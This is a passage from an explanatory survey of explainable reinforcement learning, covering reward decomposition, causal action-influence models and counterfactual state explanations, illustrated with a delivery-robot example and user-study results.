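The lists show that the drone prefers the coins because they arrive sooner. For the delivery robot, the lists are

long: −1, −1, −1, −1, +9

short: −1, −1, +5

and they add up to 5 and 3 as before.

Lists are particularly useful for spotting the effects of discounting. With γ at 0.8, the robot switches to the short route, and the lists become −1, −0.8, −0.64, −0.51, +3.69 for the long route and −1, −0.8, +3.2 for the short one. A developer can see that the late delivery has lost more than half its value. The named parts would be confusing here because the delivery part would be about 4.1 for the long route and 5.8 for the short one, which would make it look as if the long route delivered less often.

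But the lists contain averages, which can hide a risk. On the last step of the short route, the robot receives +9 on nine trips out of ten and −31 on the tenth, for an average of +5. A dispatcher who saw the +5 might think that the short route just gives a smaller reward for each delivery.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes how to split a value by both time and reward type. The +5 then splits into +9 for deliveries, −1 for the step and −3 for falls, which shows what the danger is and where it lies.

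### Training an agent to predict its rewards step by step

A network for temporal reward decomposition has N + 1 outputs for each action: one for each of the next N rewards and one for all later rewards combined. The agent adds up each action's outputs to choose between actions.

Towers and colleagues found that training only on the total doesn't work, because many lists add up to the same total, so they give each item its own target. The target for the first item is the reward the agent has just received. The remaining targets are the network's predictions for the next state, discounted and moved one place along. If the network has learned to predict +9 for the last step of the long route, the targets for the fourth step are −1 and +9, and those for the third are −1, −1 and +9.

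For tasks with thousands of steps, each output can cover a group of rewards. Thirty outputs can predict the next 30 rewards individually, while six outputs can cover the same period in groups of five. Larger groups need fewer outputs but show less precisely when a reward will arrive.

Towers and colleagues started from finished Atari agents instead of training new ones from scratch. They trained each new network first on the old agent's recorded experience and then in the game itself, with a penalty for departing from the old agent's policy. This took about seven hours on one graphics processor. The scores show no loss of performance:

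| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Each score for a retrained agent comes from a single training run, so the gains could be due to chance. Training was about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274.

The explanations describe the retrained agent, whose Q-values came close to the original's. If a company kept using the original, the retrained agent would only be a surrogate for it and, as with any surrogate, its explanations might not accurately reflect how the original chooses actions.

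In Atari games, the training software limits each reward to between −1 and 1. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, an expected reward of 0.9 means a 90% chance of receiving a reward. A Space Invaders agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The peaks in its predictions were sharp for the first two rewards and wider for later ones, as the timing became less certain.

The lists also make saliency maps more specific. In Breakout, a map for the next reward highlighted the ball, while a map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, comparing the lists for firing and doing nothing showed that firing brought a reward sooner but made no lasting difference. Towers and colleagues present these as examples of what developers could learn, but don't test them on users.

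### Explaining an action by its chance of success

Many people would find a probability easier to understand than a reward. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), by Francisco Cruz and colleagues, explains a robot's action by how likely it is to complete the task. The delivery robot would explain that the long route always succeeds, while the short one succeeds nine times out of ten.

Cruz and colleagues propose three ways to obtain the probability, which need different amounts of memory. The memory-based method records the robot's moves during training. As *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) sets out, it then calculates

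P = T_s / T_t

where T_t is the total number of recorded moves and T_s is the number that belonged to a successful attempt. If the robot chose the short route 1,000 times and delivered the parcel on 900 of those trips, P for that choice is 0.9. The record grows as training continues, so this method suits small problems.

The learning-based method updates a second table or network alongside the Q-values, using a flag for whether the robot completed the task in place of the reward. The introspection-based method estimates the probability of success from the Q-value, so it needs no extra record.

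Estimating the chance of success from Q-values can rank actions wrongly, because a Q-value also includes everything else the reward function counts. If the long route took eight steps, its Q-value would be 2, against 3 for the short route, but it would still succeed every time. Any formula that turns higher Q-values into higher probabilities would wrongly rate the short route as more likely to succeed.

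Even a correct probability of success would not explain the robot's choice in that case, because the robot would take the less reliable route to save five steps. Probabilities of success explain an agent's choices well when its reward depends almost entirely on success.

### Linking rewards to places and objects

A caretaker can't tell from a bar marked "falls: −3" which floor to dry. Milani and colleagues argue more generally that reward-based explanations may help people see how an agent's objectives affect its decisions, but that further steps are needed before anyone can act on them.

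Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, try to supply one such step. They train an extra model, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward. The predictors learn from the agent's experience during training but have no effect on its choices. Each one learns

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c. The absolute value makes a penalty count as a strong influence instead of a negative one.

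Suppose the robot has a predictor for falls, γ is 0.5 and the robot cannot turn back once it has entered a corridor. On the last step of the short corridor, the expected size of the penalty is 0.1 × 30 = 3. One step earlier the influence is 1.5, and at the depot it is 0.75. The average along the short route is 1.75. The average along the long route is 0.15, because on that route the robot can reach the danger only from the depot.

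When someone asks why the agent didn't take another action, the system simulates both courses and compares these averages. It then fills in a sentence such as "If the robot takes the short corridor, it will pass through a region influenced by falls; the long corridor feels safer."

Because of the "max" in the formula, each predictor estimates reward as if the agent were heading for that predictor's own source of reward, as the parts in HRA do. An influence value therefore reflects how near and how large a reward or penalty is, but not how much of it the agent will receive. For example, a staircase can have a high influence value even if the robot never falls down it.

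Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the explanations on 81 people. Participants saw an agent in a room with a green goal and several coloured shapes, some of which carried a penalty, and predicted whether the agent would go up or down. The researchers chose the dangerous shape after the first prediction, so everyone's first answer was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, usually with an explanation, and made two more predictions.

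One group received experiential explanations. A second group saw a heat map of the agent's values across the room, and a third saw the average Q-value along each path, for example 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. The last group saw only the correct answer.

| Explanation | Second prediction correct | Third prediction correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% |
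| Heat map | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Average Q-values | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The groups were small, and the percentages correspond to 18 of 21 people getting both predictions right with experiential explanations and 14 of 21 with Q-values.

Experiential explanations also had the highest average ratings on every question except trust. They scored 4.4 out of 5 for being understandable, compared with 3.3 for Q-values and 3.0 for heat maps.

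The comparison doesn't show why the experiential explanations worked better. They named the dangerous shape, which participants needed to know for the next prediction, while the other explanations left participants to work it out. A plain sentence such as "the blue squares are dangerous", produced without influence predictors, might have worked just as well.

To check fidelity, Alabdulkarim and colleagues scored each action by adding its positive influences and subtracting its negative ones. The agent took the highest-scoring action in 72% of cases. Agreement rose to 83% in states with at least one strong influence, and above 90% where influences were stronger still. The predictors are therefore most reliable near a goal or a danger, and users have more reason to doubt explanations of actions elsewhere, such as in an ordinary stretch of corridor.

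In Crafter, a more complex survival game, the combined values of 15 predictors differed from the agent's own value estimates by about 3% on average over nine runs on the same map. The explanations depend on the individual predictors, which could still be wrong because their errors can cancel out in the total.

### Explaining the reward function itself

Someone who teaches or supervises an agent may need to understand its whole reward function. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) considers agents that try to infer a person's goals through interaction. A person who can see what the agent has inferred wrongly can correct it more efficiently.

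Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah compared a broad range of ways to explain a reward function in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They varied the number of features in the reward function, measured participants' workload and tested their understanding in several ways. As the number of features increased, workload rose and understanding fell. Giving people the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of it increased workload. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than any other method except direct information, and they also reduced workload in the complex settings.

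In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) then examined what makes an abstraction good. They measured its complexity (roughly how finely it divides things up) and its distortion (the average squared error when someone predicts rewards from it).

Suppose four patches of floor carry expected penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 4. A map that groups 0 with 1 and 3 with 4 has two zones, with averages of 0.5 and 3.5 and a distortion of 0.25. A map that groups 0 with 3 and 1 with 4 is just as simple, since it also has two zones, but its distortion is 2.25, which makes it much less informative.

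In the experiment, participants saw heat maps that divided a five-by-five grid into between one and eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others used stripes largely unrelated to the rewards. Each participant saw one map for a grid where rewards declined steadily with distance from the best square, and another for a grid with random rewards. They ranked features by importance, drew the path they thought would earn the most reward, and rated their workload. The analysis covered 45 people.

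| Relationship | Random grid | Steady grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and correct ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and quality of path | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

These are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The strongest are not very surprising, because participants could read the ranking off the map, so the wrong colours would lead to the wrong ranking. The paths are better evidence that people could use what they had learned. In a second experiment, where the rewards depended on colours, distortion no longer correlated significantly with the quality of the paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that those maps were harder to read.

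*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports further experiments that varied how many tasks people did at once and how many agents they dealt with. Across the series, giving people fuller information again tended to increase their workload, and how much an abstraction helped depended on how well it suited the task and the user.

### Rewards without parts and estimates that are wrong

Some rewards have no natural parts. An agent that receives 1 for winning a game of chess and 0 otherwise has a single reward type, so a chart of expected reward by type would have one bar and show only the Q-value. Splitting the reward by time doesn't help much either, because the reward is zero at every step until the game ends.

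*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) describes a way to learn how to split a reward into parts. It aims for parts that an agent can collect one at a time, without also collecting the others. The method might separate deliveries to two different offices, but it is less likely to separate deliveries from steps, since the robot cannot make a delivery without walking. The learned parts have no names, so somebody has to work out what each one means.

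A learned reward model raises a similar problem. When developers reward a language model for outputs that people prefer, the reward often comes from a neural network that predicts those preferences as a single number, without labelled parts. Even an accurate explanation of that number may not reflect what people wanted. If staff rated the robot's trips and always disliked those past a wet floor, the reward model might have learned to penalise the warning sign instead of the water, and a bar marked "safety" would hide the mistake.

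Milani and colleagues describe one partial solution by Ioana Bica and co-authors, which models an expert's reward function as preferences over the outcomes of alternative actions. This shows the trade-offs in terms of outcomes that people can recognise, provided someone has chosen suitable outcomes to compare.

All these explanations depend on the agent's estimates, and a contrastive explanation also depends on its estimate for the action it rejected. That estimate is often less reliable than the one for the chosen action, because an agent that has learned to avoid the short corridor stops collecting evidence about it. If someone repairs the floor, the chart will still show −3 for falls, and a dispatcher could discover the error only by sending the robot down the short corridor again and comparing its actual falls with the agent's prediction.

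## Causal models that answer "why" and "why not" questions

A chart of expected rewards shows that the delivery robot takes the long route mainly to avoid falls, but it doesn't show what makes the robot fall. A causal model describes how one thing brings about another, so a program can use it to trace an action to its results and estimate what a different action would have led to.

### Causes written as equations

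A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that say how some of them depend on others. Suppose that a caretaker mops the short corridor on some mornings, which leaves water on the floor, and puts out a warning sign. If each variable on the right is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model is

water = mopping

sign = mopping

chance of a fall = 0.1 × water × short route

Mopping and the choice of route are exogenous variables, which means their values come from outside the model, so they have no equations. The other variables are endogenous. Researchers usually draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. Here, one arrow runs from mopping to the sign and another from water to falls, but none runs from the sign to falls.

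We can use the equations to predict the effects of changes that nobody has made. To model removing the sign, we set "sign" to 0 and leave the other equations alone. The chance of a fall on the short route stays at 0.1. Setting "water" to 0 instead lowers it to 0. Someone with only records of past trips could easily miss this difference, because every fall happened on a morning with both a sign and a wet floor.

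Most of this work uses definitions from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They count water on the floor as a cause of a fall because there is an alternative situation in which the floor is dry and the fall doesn't happen. They define an explanation more narrowly, as only the causes that the explainee doesn't already know.

### Arrows that carry actions

Madumal and colleagues adapted these models to agents by attaching an action to each arrow. In their action influence model, a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. For the robot, the arrow from water to falls would apply only to the action "take the short route", and the equation would be "chance of a fall = 0.1 × water".

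Their main example is an agent that plays a reduced version of StarCraft II with four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines (soldiers) and attacking. The researchers drew a graph of nine variables by hand, in which the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains marines. The arrows end at the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, which bring the rewards.

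A complete explanation of an action includes every arrow on the paths from that action to a reward. This could overwhelm people if the graph is large, so Madumal and colleagues mention only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables just before the reward, and the reward itself. The end of this chain represents the agent's goal.

### "Why not build barracks?"

Suppose that the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The program answers in four steps:

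1. **Actual chain.** It follows the arrows from the action the agent took: supply depots → army size → enemy units and buildings destroyed. At this moment, the agent has one depot, two barracks and 22 units.
2. **Counterfactual chain.** It follows the arrows from the action in the question: barracks → army size → enemy units and buildings destroyed. It then uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which building barracks would be the best choice. These are the same as the current conditions, except that there are three depots.
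3. **Difference.** It compares the two sets of values and, as a contrastive explanation should, keeps only what differs, which is one depot against three.
4. **Sentence.** It fills in a template. The answer is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it provides more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

Readers learn from the template's sentence that the agent is trying to get more depots, but not that three would be enough for it to switch to barracks. That number is the most useful part of the calculation because it would help them predict what the agent will do next.

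### Fitting the equations

The hand-drawn graph specifies which variables affect which, but not by how much. To find the amounts, Madumal and colleagues record the state, action, reward and next state at every step of the agent's training. They then use regression, which fits an equation to data, to predict each variable from the variables that point to it in the graph. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for building depots.

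These equations are much simpler than a full model of the game. Madumal and colleagues argue that rough equations are good enough for explanations, and that people can specify the direction of the arrows fairly easily and check them against data.

They tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, the program calculated how far the predicted value of a variable was from its current value, then picked the action with the largest gap. With linear equations, its predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 68.4% in Lunar Lander, but only 56.9% in a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk. The walking robot has continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, and a model with one equation for each separate action can't represent these accurately.

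### The first study with users

Madumal and colleagues then recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them equally into four groups. One group received the causal explanations described above. Another received a more detailed version, with smaller actions added to the graph. The third received "relevant variable" explanations, an older type of explanation in which people are told, for example, that an action is likely to increase a certain variable. The fourth only watched the game.

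Participants watched five 15-second clips. Those given explanations could ask "why" or "why not" about any action, and saw the answer as a sentence beside part of a graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | p-value for the difference from abstract causal |
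|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 | – |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 0.034 |
| None | 8.53 | 0.006 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call values below 0.05 significant. The abstract causal explanations therefore scored significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations or no explanation. The detailed version did not score significantly higher than either.

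Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, almost as high as the average score without explanations. But hardly anyone chose that answer. When the researchers rescored it as 0, the mean scores fell by at most 0.1, which corresponds to about six of the 960 answers. So participants predicted correctly about 68% of the time with abstract causal explanations and 53% without any.

Half of the predictions involved a causal chain that participants had already seen, but with different numbers. The other half required them to combine chains from different clips, and they did slightly worse on these. The gain therefore did not come only from remembering particular answers, although all the clips showed one agent playing one game.

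Participants also rated the abstract causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable explanations. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent did not differ significantly, even though their predictions did, so asking only about understanding would have missed the main benefit.

The explanations had no significant effect on whether people found the agent predictable, reliable or safe, or felt confident in it. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need to interact with the agent for longer before they trust it, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, an explanation that raised trust would have misled people.

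### What people put in their own explanations

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a sequel by the same researchers, returned to the start of the design cycle to study how people explain this kind of agent. The researchers showed 30 people the StarCraft II agent with causal explanations, an older type of explanation or none. Each person then watched eight new clips, predicted the agent's next action and explained its behaviour in their own words.

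The researchers labelled the ideas in the 240 explanations. People most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, such as the number of barracks. The third most common idea was something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers for attacks.

Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, building barracks makes it possible to train soldiers, who then destroy enemies. Similarly, when the delivery robot stops at a charger, it can then make the long trip to deliver the parcel. The researchers call the later action the "distal" action. Their first model left it out because the model described an action only by the variables that action changed and the final goal.

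The experiment may have exaggerated how often people think this way. Participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, so they were already thinking about future actions. Two-thirds of them had also read explanations from a program first, which may have influenced their wording.

### Adding the policy and the next action

The follow-up work also corrected a problem with fidelity. The equations in an action influence model describe how the game responds to actions, not how the agent chooses them. The researchers acknowledge that the equations can therefore show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent took it. For example, if an agent built a depot for a bad reason, the model would still give a good reason for building it.

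The new method therefore trains a decision tree to copy the agent's choices, and uses this surrogate policy to find the reasons for an action. The tree has only as many endpoints as the agent has actions, which keeps it short. Some of its conditions may involve variables that are unrelated to the action's effects, so the method keeps only the variables that also appear in the action's causal chain.

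To answer a "why not" question, the program looks for a small change that would lead the tree to a different action. Suppose the tree selects depots when the agent has more than two barracks, and the agent has three. The program lowers the number to 1.99, just below the cutoff, and the tree now selects barracks. Barracks come in whole numbers, so the result means that the agent would have built more barracks if it had two or fewer.

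A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order and carries information forward from earlier items, uses the agent's recent states and actions to predict a later action, called the distal action. The explanation includes this action only if it lies on the causal chain of the current one, because the current action doesn't necessarily enable the action that usually follows it.

For an agent that trains marines instead of building barracks, the old explanation was that marines give it more units, which help it destroy the enemy. The new explanation adds that the army is below its optimal size of 18 and that training marines will enable an attack.

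The researchers compared how often the old equations and the new tree predicted the agent's next action:

| Task | Best result with equations | Short decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Two-legged walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree should do better because it learns directly from the agent's choices, but it still mispredicts more than a quarter of the actions in Lunar Lander and nearly a third in the walking task. Many explanations in these two tasks would therefore give reasons for an action the agent wouldn't take.

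### The second study with users

Ninety people took part in the next test, which used three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the first, the agent fought an opponent, as in the earlier study. In the second, it rescued a missing unit. In the third, the agent and the participant each controlled part of the map and had to build a series of structures together. Each person saw all three scenarios, one with no explanation, one with the older causal explanations and one with distal explanations.

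Participants made four predictions per scenario. In the collaborative task, the question was what they themselves should do next to help the agent.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an opponent | 38% correct | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative building | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario. They were significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative task, where the proportion of correct answers rose from 0.50 to 0.81. That task was also the only one in which people rated distal explanations significantly higher than causal ones on all four measures of quality.

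The researchers say they need further studies to find out why. One likely reason is that a person who has to support an agent needs to know what it plans to do next, and distal explanations provide this information. A person who only watches the agent can often guess its next action from the situation.

The older explanations produced weaker results than in the first study, and did not help significantly in the rescue or collaborative tasks. In the fighting scenario, their advantage over no explanation was significant when the researchers counted every answer separately (p = 0.019), but not quite when they compared people's scores (p = 0.056). The second comparison is safer because one person's four answers are not independent. Causal explanations of this kind may therefore help less, or in fewer situations, than the 120-person study suggested.

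### Learning the graph from data

Both methods need someone to draw the graph. If that person leaves out an arrow, regression can't add it, so the explanations will omit that cause. This is manageable for nine variables, but the researchers accept that drawing a graph may become infeasible in larger domains. Saulières found only five works that explain actions with causal models. The two by Madumal and colleagues use hand-drawn graphs, and the other three use learned ones.

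Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the graph with statistical tests in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*. Their program draws an arrow from one variable to another only if the first still helps to predict the second when all the other variables are known. For the delivery robot, the warning sign doesn't help to predict falls once you know whether the floor is wet, so the program draws no arrow from the sign to falls. But the test needs some mornings with only the sign or only the water. If the two always appear together, each makes the other redundant, and the program would draw no arrow to falls from either.

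The program also handles continuous actions, such as setting an engine's throttle, by learning weights that depend on the action's numerical value instead of fitting separate equations for each action. The weights show how strongly each variable matters under that action, and the program ignores weights below a threshold. In an artificial environment with misleading correlations, this method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 97.0% when learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% when using the weights without a learned graph.

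In a version of StarCraft II where the goal is to train marines, the method correctly found that depots allow the agent to build barracks, and that barracks allow it to train marines. But its causal graph had no arrow from workers to money, although workers gather the resources that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not experimented enough with building workers. A developer could use the missing arrow to improve training, but the graph would mislead a beginner who relied on it to learn the game.

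Yu and colleagues did not test their explanations on people, and the evidence in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does not involve users either. In that paper, explanations from a learned causal model varied 82% less on average across similar states than random explanations did. Random explanations are a very low standard for comparison, and explanations can be consistent across similar states but still wrong.

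### Replacing the graph with experiments

When several agents interact, a causal graph can become too large to use and may need constant updating. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a simulator instead. If a passenger asks why a self-driving car changed lanes, the paper's system, CEMA, goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways events could have continued. It then compares the simulations with a lane change to those without one. If the car reaches its destination sooner when it changes lanes, CEMA gives saving time as the purpose. If the car tends to change lanes when the vehicle ahead slows down, CEMA gives the slowdown as the cause.

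CEMA still found the main causes when the number of vehicles increased to 20. But it needs a reasonably good simulator, and the car in these tests chose its route by searching through possible plans instead of following a policy learned by reinforcement learning.

To test the explanations, Gyevnar and colleagues first asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as the best human ones. Participants asked about trust after seeing the explanations gave slightly higher ratings than those asked beforehand. Nobody had to predict what the car would do, so the study doesn't show whether people understood the car better.

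Experiments can also explain a whole policy. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add small random changes to an agent's continuous actions and record how these affect its total reward. They use the results to learn a simple model with one overall cause of success or failure, made up of the states and actions that matter most at each moment.

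One agent studied by Kekić and colleagues had learned to swing a pendulum upright. The task is symmetrical, but the model showed that the agent did better when it swung clockwise. In a simulation of robot table tennis, the model showed that the robot received less reward when its arm swung forward too early, and that balls near the outer edge of the table were harder to return. A separate analysis of 400 missed balls supported the second finding. The researchers did not test whether people could use the coloured charts that display these results.

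### Causal graphs of strategy

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue in *CausalXRL* that attaching actions to the arrows of a causal graph is uninformative in games with many units. An arrow showing that soldiers destroy the enemy's base when they attack adds nothing people couldn't see by watching. Their graphs instead connect quantities that matter to strategy, such as how many soldiers of each type the two sides have.

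CausalXRL tests whether one quantity affects another by fitting many small regression trees to recorded games. The trees estimate how much the second quantity would change if the first were higher and everything else stayed the same. If the 95% range of estimates lies entirely above or below zero, the program draws an arrow from the first quantity to the second in its causal graph. Building the graph took half a second or less in four test environments, compared with up to 23 seconds for two older methods that rely on independence tests.

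A global graph summarises many games, and a local graph gives the strength of each effect in one situation. In one example from MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, the local graph showed that barracks would give the agent more Ranged soldiers, which would reduce the number of enemy Heavy soldiers. A Ranged soldier from the new barracks did later eliminate a Heavy one.

Which arrows appear depends on how strict the test is. Moving from a 95% to a 99% range removed three arrows from the global graph, including a pair that showed the agent's Heavy and Ranged soldiers each reducing the other. A similar pair in a local graph confused one expert, who needed help to see that it represented a choice to build one type or the other.

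Predictions based on the local graphs matched the agent's action in 86.0% of cases in a small version of MicroRTS, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary decision tree. The tree did better in the much simpler cart-pole task, with 94.1% against 91.4%. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with action influence models, because the two explain different things. They describe their graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not as accounts of its internal reasoning.

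Eight experienced players of strategy games tested CausalXRL. They answered all eight prediction questions correctly with local graphs, but only four of eight when given Shapley-based scores for each input and the chance to look back at earlier states. The study was too small for a statistical comparison. One question asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy soldiers, which is the kind of question a graph of effects is particularly well suited to answer.

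The players rated the local graphs above 4 out of 5 for understanding, satisfaction and sufficiency, and at 4 or more on three questions about trust. They did not rate the Shapley scores on these measures, so the ratings don't show which explanation they preferred.

CausalXRL can learn the causal links between variables, but people still have to choose the variables. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure in which several experts suggest variables independently, debate their disagreements over recorded games and then vote. The method assumes that the list includes every relevant variable, so an omission can produce false causes. For example, if nobody lists the water in the delivery robot's corridor, the program may show the warning sign as a cause of the falls, and a manager might remove the sign to make the corridor safer.

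## Showing what would have to change for the agent to act differently

One way to answer a "why not" question is to use a causal graph to trace the effects of the action the agent rejected. Another is to show a counterfactual state, a slightly altered situation in which the agent would have taken that action. The explainee compares it with the actual situation to work out what made the difference. Saulières found only five methods that produce such states.

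### The nearest state with a different action

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, define the task formally. Given a state s and an action a′ that the agent did not choose, the method has to find

s′ = argmin d(s, x), over all states x where π(x) = a′

Here d is the distance between two states, and "argmin" picks the x that makes this distance smallest.

Suppose the delivery robot's state includes p, the current risk of a fall in the short corridor, and n, the number of steps on the long route. The short route is worth 7 − 40p and the long one 10 − n. Today p is 0.1 and n is 5, so the short route is worth 3 and the robot takes the long one, which is worth 5. If only p may change, the nearest counterfactual state in which the robot takes the short route has a risk just below 0.05. If only n may change, the nearest such state has a long route of 8 steps, which is worth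 2.

The choice of d determines which of these two states is nearer. If one step counts as much as 0.01 of risk, three extra steps are a smaller change than a 0.05 drop in risk. If one step counts as much as 0.05, the drop is the smaller change. The designer has to make this choice, and it matters to the staff because a caretaker can dry a floor but can't easily lengthen a corridor.

### Why the recipe for classifiers falls short

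Researchers first developed counterfactual explanations for classifiers, such as a program that rejects loan applications. An early recipe by Sandra Wachter and colleagues searches for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original application, f(x′) is the program's output for the altered one and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalises missing the desired decision, the second penalises changing too much, and λ sets the balance.

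Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this approach can't be applied directly to agents. They applied a method built for classifiers to a chess position and asked when a particular move would be best. The method returned a position that looked much like the original but couldn't be reached from it by any sequence of legal moves. In chess, similar-looking positions can be many moves apart.

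Chance events can also undo a change, as when a dispatcher has the short corridor dried but someone spills coffee there before the robot sets off. Another problem is that agents lack the set of training examples that shows what a realistic input looks like for a classifier. Researchers can record the states an agent visits, but the record leaves out states it would have visited with a different goal.

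Gajcin and Dusparic also object that an agent's action can depend on its goals, its priorities and past events. A passenger in a self-driving taxi, for example, may wonder why it takes a detour when it is on its way to collect someone else. If the taxi's state includes its current goal, a counterfactual state can change that goal too. But the reward function isn't part of the state, so a developer can't discover by changing the floor that the robot would take the short route if the penalty for a fall were 5 instead of 30.

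They therefore revise seven properties that researchers ask of counterfactuals:

| Property | For a classifier | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The output changes to the desired one | The output may be an action, a plan or a whole policy |
| Proximity | The input stays similar | The two states should also be close in time |
| Actionability | Features nobody can change, such as age, stay fixed | The environment's rules fix other features, such as where the goal is |
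| Sparsity | Few features change | Some changes cost more than others; a new goal may cost more than a new position |
| Realism | The result resembles the training examples | Researchers first have to define "realistic" |
| Causality | Changes respect cause and effect | The environment's own actions ensure this |
| Recourse | A list of steps leads to the new input | Those steps must be actions the environment allows |

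Reachability falls under proximity here. Gajcin's (2025) thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, makes it a separate requirement, along with the certainty of the outcome.

### Redrawing the game screen

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, use neural networks to draw altered Atari screens. Their method separates the look of a screen from the information that determines the agent's action:

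1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers.
2. A discriminator tries to work out the agent's action probabilities from those numbers. The encoder learns to prevent this, so the numbers keep the scenery but lose the clues to the action.
3. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities together. It has to rely on the probabilities for whatever the numbers lack.
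4. To produce a counterfactual, the method takes the agent's internal representation of the screen and adjusts it in small steps. Each step raises the probability of the desired action while staying close to the start.
5. The generator redraws the screen with the new probabilities.

Setting the desired action's probability to 1 would be quicker, but it could produce unrealistic images. To avoid such images, step 4 also makes its adjustments in a compressed version of the representation, which another network learns.

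In Q*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid and colours its cubes, one image showed that the agent would hop up and left if the cube to its upper right had already been coloured. Other images failed, including one from the submarine game Seaquest that contained two submarines, which never occurred in the training data.

Thirty people rated screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, counterfactual screens 4.00, and screens from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93.

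Olson and colleagues then asked 60 people to find a faulty agent. Two agents played Space Invaders about equally well, but one couldn't see its own ship. Participants watched a video of each agent and said which was faulty. They then studied 20 explanations, saw a chart of their own answers about what each agent paid attention to, and chose again. Half of the participants received generated counterfactuals, and the rest received real screens, chosen from 25 million recorded frames as the closest where the agent had acted differently.

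| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Closest real screen | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

After seeing the generated images, 60% of that group could also name the exact fault, which none of them had managed before.

Every group saw explanations, so extra time and the chart could account for some of the gain. But the participants who saw real screens also had the extra time and the chart, and they did not improve, so the generated images are the likelier cause. The task also suited the method, because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactuals and participants only had to notice which object stayed still.

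### Translating screens from one action to another

A counterfactual image can look convincing without changing the agent's action. When Huber and colleagues fed counterfactuals from the older method back to five agents, the agents took the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time. They point out that the older method never directly trains its generator to produce screens that lead the agent to take that action. Saulières reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man example meant to show when the agent would turn left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the image.

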